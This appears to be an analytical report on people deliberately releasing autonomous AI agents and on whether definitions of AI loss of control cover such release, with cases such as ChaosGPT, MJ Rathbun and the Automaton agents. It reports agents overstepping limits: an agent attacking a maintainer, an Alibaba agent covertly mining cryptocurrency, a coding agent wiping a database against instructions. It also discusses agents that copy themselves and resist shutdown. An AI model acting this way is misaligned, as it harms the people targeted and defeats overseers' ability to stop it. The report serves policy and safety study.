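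Automatons run on Conway Cloud, the project's own hosting service, for which Wen was buying the servers. They can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through the same service. Conway could therefore shut down the agents it hosts, and the model companies could cut off access to their models. Each agent's creator has "full audit rights" to every change the agent makes to itself. These rights only let the creator see what is happening, which MJ Rathbun's operator usually didn't check. Creators can also top up an agent's balance, so an agent that keeps running may not have earned anything.

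Wen was paying for a lot of this himself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview from 19 February, reports that he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He said thousands of automatons were checking GitHub for new versions of the software, but this shows only that the programs were running. He was vague about which of them made money, saying that a successful agent would not reveal its methods. He may be right, but that leaves no evidence that they earned enough to keep themselves running. Because the agents fetch updates, whoever maintains the software could also have some influence over them.

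Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied to Wen's announcement, "Bro, this is wrong." According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, his main concern was the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. The longer an AI acts before people correct it, the further it can pursue the wrong thing. Even supervised systems often produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and he expected more independence to make this worse. He also objected to calling such agents sovereign when they depend on centralised models and hosting.

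Buterin can consistently say that Automaton is not sovereign and that making it sovereign would be a bad idea. These objections may seem to conflict because an agent that depends on a few companies is easier to correct.

Wen came closest to replying in the interview, where he argued on safety grounds that it is better to develop such agents in the open, where people can watch them evolve, than behind closed doors. Openness helps outsiders find problems, but it shortens the delay that worries Buterin only if somebody is watching a particular agent and can correct it. Anyone who copies the code can also remove its safeguards. Wen's argument doesn't address the point about centralised infrastructure either. The evidence from February suggests that Automaton was an agent with a wallet and generous funding from a sponsor.

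### Harm that continues after the agent stops

An agent that is easy to stop can still do something that can't be undone. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency creates three new routes to harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that no bank can halt or reverse an agent's payments. Anonymity makes it hard to trace a payment to an agent, or even to tell that an agent made it. Automaticity means that a smart contract can pay strangers for their help without either side having to trust the other.

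In one hypothetical case, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if somebody later finds the agent and shuts it down, the contract remains on the blockchain, where it can keep taking victims' money.

None of the real incidents they describe involved an agent that people tried and failed to stop. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and started mining cryptocurrency. The first two cases support the claim about irreversible payments, and the third shows an agent seeking resources without instructions.

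Marino and Juels recommend testing agents before giving them access to cryptocurrency, limiting their spending, requiring a human signature on some payments, and building kill switches into the contracts they create. These measures must be in place beforehand, and an operator who wants an unsupervised agent may not bother. The two also acknowledge that blockchains are less anonymous and less irreversible than their reputation suggests, and that some critics would call the harms familiar cryptocurrency crimes with a new perpetrator. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at a much larger scale and may pursue harmful intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

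### How close is any agent in late 2026?

No published test or case up to early December 2026 shows an agent paying all its own costs from ordinary business over a sustained period, or an agent's copies surviving a serious attempt to remove them. Qu and colleagues accepted in April that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist, and the business tests since then support that.

Qu and colleagues nonetheless expect such agents soon, and argue that developers would have reasons to build them. An agent that does not depend on a single platform might be more profitable because it is harder for any one platform to ruin. Some people would also release one as an experiment or for ideological reasons. This second argument is more convincing, given how many people in this report have released agents out of curiosity. The profit argument is weaker because a developer who wants the profits has a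 reason to keep some control over the money. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with their developer, who could then cut off the funds.

The paper's evidence that people are already building partial versions of such agents is mixed. It describes Truth Terminal as managing its own wallet, but Ayrey held the keys. Spore.fun is a better example, although its developers kept a kill switch.

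Qu and colleagues also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would make self-sovereign agents rarer but not impossible, and that a few could still matter, as early computer viruses did. This seems right, but it does not show that any particular agent would survive once the companies it depends on were looking for it.

The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. A self-funding agent that avoided attention would look much like any other customer of a hosting company, and Marino and Juels warn that routine trading by such an agent might go unnoticed. Costs are also falling, and Fable was fairly close to breaking even if its model bill is excluded. An agent could therefore meet the first condition fairly soon, at least for some narrow kind of work. It would still be at Level 2, where its hosting company could turn it off.

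## Do published definitions of loss of control cover deliberate release?

Published definitions of loss of control differ on whether they cover deliberate releases. Under some, an AI is out of control if nobody can stop it, even if its operator made it that way on purpose. Others cover only an AI that departs from what people intended or authorised, which excludes an agent that does exactly what its operator wanted. A few depend mainly on how much harm the AI does. Hardly any mention released agents, so whether a definition covers them usually depends on one or two words that were probably chosen with other cases in mind.

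### The ability to stop an AI

*International AI Safety Report* (2025), which thirty countries commissioned, according to a House of Lords Library briefing, defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control." Several later works borrow this definition. The report also defines control, as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that works on the subject often leave control undefined. Under the report's definition, an operator who could stop an agent but doesn't bother still has control.

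The word "anyone's" also matters, because it excludes cases where an operator destroys his own means of stopping an agent but a hosting company can still turn it off.

The 2025 edition distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions and stop overseeing them properly. Released agents closely resemble the passive form because nobody is watching them, but the edition's examples are people who trust an AI too much and companies or governments that delegate to keep up with competitors. Passive loss also fits awkwardly with the idea of control as an ability, since people who have stopped checking an AI's decisions can often start again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions passive loss only in a footnote. The footnote describes it as society relying too heavily on AI for important functions,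 which does not fit a hobbyist's agent.

Both editions allow that active loss of control can be deliberate, since someone might design or instruct an AI to undermine control. The 2025 edition warns that, without adequate safeguards, one motivated person with a capable enough AI might cede control to it by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests, which is almost exactly relinquishment. The possible motives it gives are a desire to cause harm, a desire to protect the AI from interference, and the belief that humanity should give way to superior AI. The 2026 edition adds emotional attachment, which might lead people to free an AI for ethical reasons. Neither edition lists curiosity or a wish for attention, which seem to explain the real cases in this report better. The 2025 edition also notes that researchers have done little work on safeguards against "intentional loss of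 control."

The two editions differ on how hard it must be to regain control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that it was unclear whether the earlier edition's phrase "no clear path" covered cases where regaining control was possible but very expensive. The 2026 edition settles this by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible." An agent that governments could remove only by shutting down much of the internet would therefore count.

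*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses nearly the same definition as the 2025 edition. It is the clearest on deliberate release, stating that loss of control could also result from "deliberate decisions by humans to release highly agentic AI systems."

The document names Conway, the project behind the Automaton agents, and Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, as early signs that such systems are an imminent concern. But Conway could shut down the agents on its own servers, so there was a clear path to regaining control. These projects are good evidence that people will release agents on purpose, but they don't meet the document's own definition of loss of control. The document also acknowledges that current AI is not capable enough to cause it.

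The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines loss of control in terms of what people are able to do. Its definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." The Code then lists possible causes, such as misalignment, deception and self-replication. The list does not mention a person deliberately releasing an AI, but does not exclude it.

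The Code's wording is ambiguous in two ways that affect released agents. First, it is unclear whether people must lose all three abilities or only one. An operator who seals an agent in tamper-proof hardware with an off switch, for example, can shut it down but not modify it. Second, the Code refers to a model, but an operator releases an agent built on one. Shutting down ChaosGPT would have stopped the agent but left OpenAI's model running for everyone else.

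The Code's definition is broader than the Safety Report's because it includes the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. The Code's definition arguably covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but the Safety Report's does not because people regained control easily.

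### Intention and permission

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes permission part of its definition. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describe an AI that "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that its operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse "undesired and unintended outcomes." A released agent has few constraints to break, and if its operator deliberately made it impossible to stop, continuing to run is not unauthorised.

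The think tank also lists seven warning signs, and one of them, unauthorised resource acquisition, depends on permission in the same way. The agent at Alibaba that started mining cryptocurrency without instructions showed this sign. An Automaton agent that buys its own computing does not, because its developer built it to do that. The list also includes deception and manipulation, and a released agent could show either one regardless of what its operator had permitted.

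Tkeshelashvili and colleagues seem to think of loss of control more broadly than they define it. They quote a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which lists an individual who "deliberately unleashes a powerful system" as one cause. Their definition would cover that case only if the system then broke a limit somebody had set.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as human oversight that "fails to adequately constrain" a general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences." The first part of the definition probably covers an agent released with no oversight at all, just as a factory that employs no safety inspector has inadequate oversight. "Unintended" is harder to apply to deliberate release. If someone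 releases an agent to cause a blackout and it causes one, they intended the result, though nobody else did. If they release it just to see what happens, they intend hardly any particular result, so almost everything the agent does could count as unintended.

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that puts more weight on instructions. Its definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes an AI that acts contrary to its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, or subverts shutdown mechanisms. The relevant intentions are those of "human designers or operators," so an agent could do what its operator wants and still meet the definition because its developer wanted something else.

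The broadest definition comes from China. Li Qiang, a law professor who wrote the entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. He started from the ordinary Chinese word, which can mean that a thing does not behave as people want or that people can no longer manage it. His definition keeps both meanings, so an AI is out of control if it does not operate according to "human-intended objectives," or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The Chinese and English versions both join these conditions with "or", so either is enough.

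Li also borrows two tests that international law uses to judge a state's control over armed groups. A state has overall control of a group if it funds or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. Effective control requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. By analogy, MJ Rathbun's operator had something like overall control, because they supplied the server, the accounts and the standing instructions. If the operator's statement is true, they did not have effective control of the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The distinction is useful for deciding who is responsible, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could have stopped the agent.

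Researchers also use intention to decide what counts as evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviours such as deception, self-preservation and replication. They took the developer's point of view and considered only loss of control that no human intended. They also excluded delegated control, in which an AI acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for orders. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible," a judgment about the quality of the evidence and not a probability.

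Their conclusion should therefore not reassure anyone about deliberate release. Much of the uncertainty in such studies is about whether a model would try to preserve itself or deceive people without being asked. An operator can ask it to, as ChaosGPT's operator did when he gave it the goal of attaining immortality.

### The amount of harm

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). They distinguish three degrees. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They place the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a threshold the US government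 has used for national emergencies.

They arrived at this scheme by reviewing 130 works, which contained 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 of the scenarios were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Persistence was hard to estimate separately, so they used the same cost figure for both measures. This is reasonable for disasters like pandemics and blackouts, which tend to cost more the longer they last. But it cannot represent an agent that nobody can stop and that does very little harm.

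This scheme also depends on intention. Persistence includes the difficulty of preventing further "unintended actions," and Stix and colleagues expect misalignment and other malfunctions to trigger loss of control. An agent that works as its operator designed it is not malfunctioning from the operator's point of view. Stix and colleagues' main advice is to limit what an AI can reach and what it has permission to do, which also requires an operator who wants to limit it.

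California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as one such incident. The phrase does not specify whose control is meant or whether the loss must be accidental. Large developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

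Another part of the law covers released agents more clearly, without using the phrase "loss of control." Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is also a reportable incident. The bill text in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes in that category cyberattacks, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, when a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." This applies whether the operator lost control of the agent or never tried to control it. A separate clause covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

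The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Qwen agent that sent strangers unsolicited invoices totaling $12,350 would have fallen far short of it, even if a court had considered the invoices attempted theft.

### Four agents under nine definitions

None of the real agents in this report has become impossible to stop, so a fair comparison needs an imaginary one. Suppose someone sets up an agent to write and sell horoscopes. He gives it its own money and a model anyone can download, and lets it copy itself to rented servers around the world. He then destroys every key and password he could use to stop it. Hosting companies and governments try but fail to remove the copies. The agent goes on selling horoscopes, as he wanted, and does no serious harm.

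The table shows whether each definition would count each agent as a loss of control.

| Definition | What decides the case | ChaosGPT | Truth Terminal | MJ Rathbun | Horoscope agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Ability to regain control | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Ability to regain control | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Ability to direct, modify or shut down | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
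| Tsinghua CISS | Departure from intended goals, or inability to intervene | Depends whose goals count | No | Yes, if nobody ordered the attack | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Departure from instructions or intended scope | Depends whose intentions count | No | Yes, if nobody ordered the attack | Arguable |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Breach of authorised limits that the operator cannot correct | No | No | No | No |
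| Somani and colleagues | Unintended and potentially catastrophic results | No | No | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Severity and persistence | At most a Deviation | At most a Deviation | Deviation | No clear place |
| SB 53, loss-of-control clause | Death or bodily injury | No | No | No | No |

The disagreement about ChaosGPT is over whose intentions count, since it followed its operator's wishes but presumably not OpenAI's. Li's "human-intended objectives" could mean the operator's, OpenAI's, or those of people in general. But if going against the developer's wishes is enough, anyone who gets a chatbot to break its maker's rules has caused a loss of control, and the term would include most misuse. The Tsinghua glossary comes close to this broad usage, since it also applies the term to cases where extremists learn from an AI how to make weapons of mass destruction.

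No definition clearly counts Truth Terminal as loss of control, though the harm to traders who presumably lost money on its coins might make it a Deviation. Andy Ayrey could change it or switch it off, and its character was so open-ended that it had little to depart from. Nobody could control the market in the coins it inspired, but these definitions concern control of an AI, not of what people do because of one.

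Whether MJ Rathbun's case counts as loss of control depends partly on whether the operator secretly ordered the attack on Shambaugh, which nobody can now check. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Tsinghua definition probably apply if the agent acted without instructions, because it then departed from its job of fixing bugs, but neither applies if the operator ordered the attack. The Safety Report's definition doesn't cover the case either way, because the operator could stop the agent. Whether the EU Code's definition applies is arguable because of the word "reliably". The agent published the attack even though its personality file told it not to be "an asshole", which suggests the operator couldn't reliably direct it, but the operator had hardly tried.

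The definitions differ most on the horoscope agent. It counts as loss of control under the Safety Report, the *Singapore Consensus*, the EU Code and the Tsinghua definition because nobody can stop it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition excludes it because its operator authorised everything it does. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might cover it, if making copies faster than companies can remove them amounts to subverting shutdown. Stix and colleagues have no category for an agent this persistent and this harmless. The other definitions exclude it because its results are neither catastrophic nor injurious.

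Some of these verdicts would change if the agent started advising its customers to stop taking their medicine. SB 53's loss-of-control clause could apply after the first injury if the agent used a frontier model. Somani and colleagues' definition would apply only if the consequences might become catastrophic, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' only if the advice broke a limit the operator had set. The verdict under the Safety Report would stay the same, because the advice wouldn't affect people's ability to stop the agent.

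### Emergency responders and regulators

Definitions based on ability and definitions based on intention both count the standard case, an AI that breaks its operator's limits and that nobody can stop, as loss of control. Both treat an obedient agent with a working off switch as under control. They differ when an agent that nobody can stop is doing what its operator wanted, and only a deliberate release produces such an agent.

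Emergency responders have good reason to prefer a definition based on the ability to regain control, because their work doesn't depend on whether the operator is pleased with the agent. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the Safety Report's 2026 definition because it limits the subject to the most serious scenarios and divides them usefully. Responders need a plan for regaining control where that would be extremely costly, but only prevention is useful where it would be impossible. His plan starts by cutting off what the AI needs, such as data centres, networks and power. Responders must then remove the threat before restoring these services, since otherwise it could start again.

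The operator's intentions matter later, during the response. Gruetzemacher divides the costly scenarios into accidental ones, which call for automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets, and adversarial ones, in which the AI works against responders, who have to escalate step by step. He has no category for deliberate release. An agent that resists shutdown because its operator told it to would behave like an adversarial one, so responders could probably treat it as one. But they would also have to find the operator, who could launch another copy as soon as the servers were back on.

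A definition based on the ability to stop an agent is much less useful as an early warning. MJ Rathbun's operator and Bottleneck Labs could both stop their agents, but both found out too late to prevent the harm. Neither case would have counted as loss of control under the Safety Report's definition.

Somani and colleagues also wrote for emergency planners, but their definition includes "unintended". Planners who took it literally would have to establish what an operator had wanted before deciding whether an incident was their responsibility. In practice they would surely act first, so the word is of little use to them. The same authors found that companies' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, which suggests that planners need a test they can apply quickly.

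Regulators of AI developers have a better reason to care about intention, because they want to know whether a company's model behaves as the company intended and whether its safeguards work. A developer can test a model for deception before selling access to it and retrain it if it fails, but neither step changes what customers intend to do with it. If every deliberate release counted as a loss of control, developers would have to report many stunts like ChaosGPT, and reports of models that had defeated their safeguards would be harder to notice. SB 53 has a separate clause for those models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that it covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

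This is a good argument for keeping deliberate releases out of one kind of report, but not for ignoring them. The developer may have been the only party that could have prevented the horoscope agent, by finding out before it published the model that the model could copy itself faster than companies could remove the copies. That ability is equally dangerous whether the model uses it on its own initiative or because a customer asked. Uuk and colleagues similarly note that tests of replication and persuasion are useful for studying misuse as well as loss of control.

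SB 53's list of catastrophic risks avoids much of the problem by listing unsupervised crimes and evasion of control separately. An official who receives a report that a released agent has caused a disaster does not have to decide whether anyone lost control of it. All the known cases fall below SB 53's threshold of harm, but the same approach could work with a lower threshold.

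## Can control be lost if no one means to use it?

Someone who lets an agent run unsupervised can deny that he has lost control of it, on the grounds that he never tried to exercise any. The argument has four steps:

1. Control over an agent is an ability to stop or redirect it, and people keep abilities they are not using.
2. An operator who could stop the agent but chooses not to therefore still has control.
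3. An operator who deliberately gives up the ability has relinquished control, which is different from losing it.
4. So nobody loses control of an agent by releasing it on purpose.

This argument is better than it may sound, because it explains why ChaosGPT never seemed to be out of control despite its threats. Its operator could stop it by pressing two keys. But the argument leaves out some of the ways an operator can lose control, as well as everyone other than the operator.

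### An ability that nobody is using

Ordinary usage supports the idea that control is an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that a person can have the ability to raise her arm when she is not raising it. Similarly, a mother who reads in the garden while her children play is in control of them, and it would be odd to say that she loses control whenever she looks at her book.

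*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell, also treats control as an ability, but defines it differently, as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be outcomes that are certain to happen anyway, such as the sunrise. To be in control, people must also be able to change their goals later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. If other people or machines do part of the work, their goals must fit those of the people in control.

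Chin and colleagues add that being in control is "an active state", in which someone or something has to act. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. One of their examples is a heating system that could keep a room warm in very cold weather, but whose owner has set it never to run at full power, so the room gets cold despite the spare capacity. An operator who has resolved never to use the off switch, whatever the agent does, is in a similar position.

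Control does not require constant effort. Chin and colleagues describe a shepherd who controls a flock with a dog, without directing each sheep. But the shepherd would presumably send the dog if the sheep headed for a road. Some operators of released agents would likewise step in if their agent started to hurt people, while others would only watch, and an outsider cannot tell which an operator would do until something goes wrong.

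It is still useful to distinguish an operator who cannot shut down an agent from one who does not, because the remedies differ. Other people can persuade an operator to use a switch, or a court can order him to, but neither helps if the switch does not work.

### The operator who reads the log a day late

It is less clear that an operator who could stop an agent but does not has "chosen" not to. Suppose an operator reads her agent's log every morning at nine. At ten on Monday, the agent starts sending insulting emails to her customers. She has a working off switch on her desk all day, but she does not choose whether to use it, because she does not know there is anything to stop. On Tuesday morning she reads the log and stops the agent within a minute, but by then the customers have read the emails.

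On Monday the operator had control of the agent, but hardly any over the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction between doing something by luck and being able to do it on purpose. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, in a sense, but could not have done it at will. The operator could have stopped the agent at will at any moment that day. She could have prevented the emails only by luck, for example if she had happened to switch the agent off that morning to install an update.

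Her chance of preventing a harm depends on how fast it happens. Suppose she checks the log every T hours, needs s hours to stop the agent once she sees a problem, and has d hours from the first sign in the log until the harm is irreversible. If that sign is equally likely to appear at any time between two checks, her chance of stopping the agent in time is

(d − s) / T

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. If she checks daily and needs half an hour to respond, she has about a 6% chance of preventing a harm that takes two hours. She is certain to prevent one that takes three days. She could therefore have good control over a slow leak of money and almost none over a burst of emails, with the same switch on her desk.

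Chin and colleagues give the example of a security guard who passes a door every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to break in. The guard may be strong enough to deal with any intruder, but his strength is little use if he arrives after the burglary.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can be present and able to intervene but still lack meaningful control over a weapon, because she has too little information or too few options. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on, for example, is part of the process but doesn't really control it.

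Control can also be divided among several people. Nyholm's *A new control problem?* (2022) lists five aspects of control: whether a thing does what we want, and whether we can understand it, monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, the lab could stop the agents, but the strangers who received their spam did the monitoring that mattered. That arrangement protects people only as quickly as complaints reach someone who can stop the agents.

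An operator can also lose the ability to stop an agent without anyone noticing. Her password might expire, the hosting company might change its login system, or she might lose the phone that receives her security codes. Because she isn't trying to stop the agent, she goes on believing that she could.

This is a serious problem for the four-step argument, which allows an operator only to keep the ability or give it up. She did neither, but lost control, in the most ordinary sense, of an agent she had released on purpose.

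### Giving control away and missing it later

Whether relinquishing control counts as losing it depends partly on what "lose" means. The word can describe an accident, such as losing keys, or something done on purpose, such as losing weight. A gambler who freely bets his wages can still lose them. Nyholm uses the word broadly in discussing an experimental self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. People often describe such cases as handing control over to the car, and he concludes that we lose control "by giving it away."

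English usage does not settle whether control can be lost when no one means to use it. Relinquishment is still a useful separate term, because safeguards against a disobedient agent do not stop an operator from willingly giving up control.

A harder case is an operator who changes his mind. Suppose that in March he destroys his only means of stopping an agent, and in June he wants it to stop. Chin and colleagues count the ability to change one's goals as part of control, and they mention AI systems that their owners may be unable to turn off because the systems run remotely or on a blockchain. On their account, the operator lacks control in June because he can't stop the agent from pursuing a goal he has abandoned, even though he got what he wanted in March.

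A defender of the argument can reply, sometimes with good reason, that the operator agreed to this. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer toward them, so his later struggles showed that the plan was working. An operator might similarly destroy a key so that people who buy the agent's tokens can trust him not to interfere, which makes his inability to change his mind part of what he is selling.

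Giving up one kind of control can increase another. Chin and colleagues call this the "control paradox", a term from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. A manager who dictates every step of a complicated research project may get a worse answer than one who lets the researchers choose their own methods. Likewise, an operator who stops editing an agent's posts may get closer to a larger goal, such as creating a popular artwork.

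But the defender's reply works only if the operator understood what he was agreeing to. Ulysses knew what the danger was and roughly how long it would last. Someone who releases an agent with open-ended goals knows much less about what it will be doing in three months. He agreed to give up the switch, but could not have considered every reason he might later want it back. "Relinquished" fairly describes what he did at release, but that doesn't help him if one of those reasons arises.

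### When the goal is to see what happens

Some operators seem to want only to see what an agent will do. Chin and colleagues define a goal as a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states. This definition has the odd consequence that almost any outcome meets such an operator's goal, whether the agent makes a fortune, invents a religion or sits idle for a month.

Once the agent is running, something is almost certain to happen. The operator is therefore not in control with respect to the goal of making something happen, because nothing he does makes much difference to whether he achieves it. He cannot lose control with respect to that goal either, since hardly any result would count as a failure.

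This would support the four-step argument's conclusion for a different reason, that the operator never had any control to lose. Lee (2021) defends a more general version of this view in *Are We Losing Control?* He answers his title's question with "no", because "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have."

Lee, an engineer writing about technology as a whole, rejects the idea that people design it from the top down. He compares software engineers to sources of mutation in evolution. In his view, existing tools and the culture in which people use a product shape it more than its designers' decisions do. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Boatbuilders copy the boats that come back, so the sea in effect determines the design. Lee also asks who "we" are, since he thinks it absurd to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything.

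This is a fairly good description of the memecoin market around Truth Terminal, which nobody designed. It is much less convincing about a single agent, because the day before launch the operator has complete control over whether to start it, and afterward he can often still switch it off. Even for technology as a whole, Lee thinks that people can redirect the process gradually, as gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. In a later chapter, *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee considers to what extent humans control the development of technology, a question that allows for more answers than yes and no.

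There is also reason to doubt operators who claim that they only want to see what happens, partly because they may fail to see it. If the agent stops keeping a log or moves to a server the operator doesn't know about, the operator has lost control of the experiment even by their own standard.

Most operators also have goals they do not mention, such as staying out of court or not getting anyone killed. Chin and colleagues allow observers to infer goals from behaviour. MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a social experiment, but responded to complaints by telling the agent to be more professional, and eventually deleted it. Somebody who wanted only to watch would have had no reason to do either. A useful question for such an operator is what would make him shut the agent down. If he has an answer, he wants something the agent could prevent, and he can lose control over that.

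### People who never agreed

An operator's consent determines, at most, whether he himself has lost control. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one person can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it.

Scott Shambaugh never had control of MJ Rathbun, so he could not lose it. But he did lose some control over his own affairs, the kind of control Chin and colleagues care about most, when he spent hours answering the attack.

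Whether control has been lost can depend on the level considered. The Qwen agent's email provider kept control of its own service by blocking the agent, but it could not stop the spam from reaching people through Stripe.

People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of an organisation that can easily answer one request for information but not a thousand at once. Volunteers who review code are in the same position when agents send them more than they can read, even if every agent has an operator with a working off switch.

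This is a very broad notion of control. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control happens all the time, for example when people miss trains. By that standard, everyone who has been ill or lost an election has lost some control, as has almost every crime victim. An operator could admit that his agent caused this kind of loss and still deny that anyone lost control of the agent.

Nyholm distinguishes direct control, such as a driver has over a car, from the indirect control of a passenger whose chauffeur follows instructions. The public has indirect control over many agents, because a court can order an operator to switch his agent off, and the order works as long as he has a switch. If he destroys the only switch, he gives up his own control, but the court loses its control without having agreed to it.

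If hosting companies and governments cannot stop the agent by other means, the public has lost control of the agent itself because of something the operator did on purpose, so the four-step argument's conclusion is false. A narrower claim is still true: an operator who keeps a working switch and knows when to use it has not lost control, and one who knowingly destroys it has given up his own share of control.

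### Whether control is always good

Some people might accept that a release can be a loss of control and see nothing wrong with it. Nyholm objects that writers on AI tend to assume that more control is better. People admire self-control, but they condemn one person's control over another and call someone who wants too much control a control freak. Complete control can also be dangerous. In an example Nyholm borrows from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order causes a crash when a passenger tells it to stop on a highway.

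Nyholm is most concerned with robots that look and behave like people. He doubts that they will ever have humanlike minds, but he thinks that wanting complete control over such a robot symbolises something bad, because it resembles wanting complete control over a person. Not controlling the robot would also be unsafe, so he proposes that we avoid building them without a very strong reason.

That is not much help to someone who wants to free an agent for ethical reasons. Most released agents are programs that write text, so the symbolic objection to controlling them is weaker, though it may have some force for an agent with a human name and a personality. If controlling an agent really were wrong, releasing it would be justifiable but would still be a loss of control. A loss of control can also be harmless. Chin and colleagues point out that the people in a house do not automatically freeze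 when the thermostat breaks.

### Responsibility without control

An operator may be responsible for what an agent does even after he no longer has control over it. Operators who say they have not lost control usually also want to say they have done nothing wrong, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. When he crashes, he may be too drunk to control the car or his own decisions, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, since they trace responsibility back to a time when the person could have acted differently. Nyholm also compares losing control of an AI system to drinking and then losing control of a car.

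An operator who destroys his off switch is in much the same position as the driver. He cannot stop the agent when it harms someone, but he could have kept the switch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have an even closer comparison for the operator who wants to see what happens. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result will be random and cannot blame the coin for it.

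"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon whose commander wants to spare civilians would have to recognise civilians and not fire at them. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

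Neither condition requires a person to approve each action or stand by to shut the agent down. An unattended agent could therefore be under meaningful human control if it reliably did what the relevant people had good reason to want. Even with an attentive operator, an agent might not be under such control if the operator did not understand it.

The reasons don't have to be good ones, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They think the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. The same would be true of a malicious operator whose agent competently did what he asked. An operator who only wants to see what happens probably fails the tracking condition, because he has given the agent few reasons to respond to, and it may carry on when he would want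 it to stop. But his responsibility can still be traced to the launch, especially if the software came with a warning, as Auto-GPT's continuous mode did.

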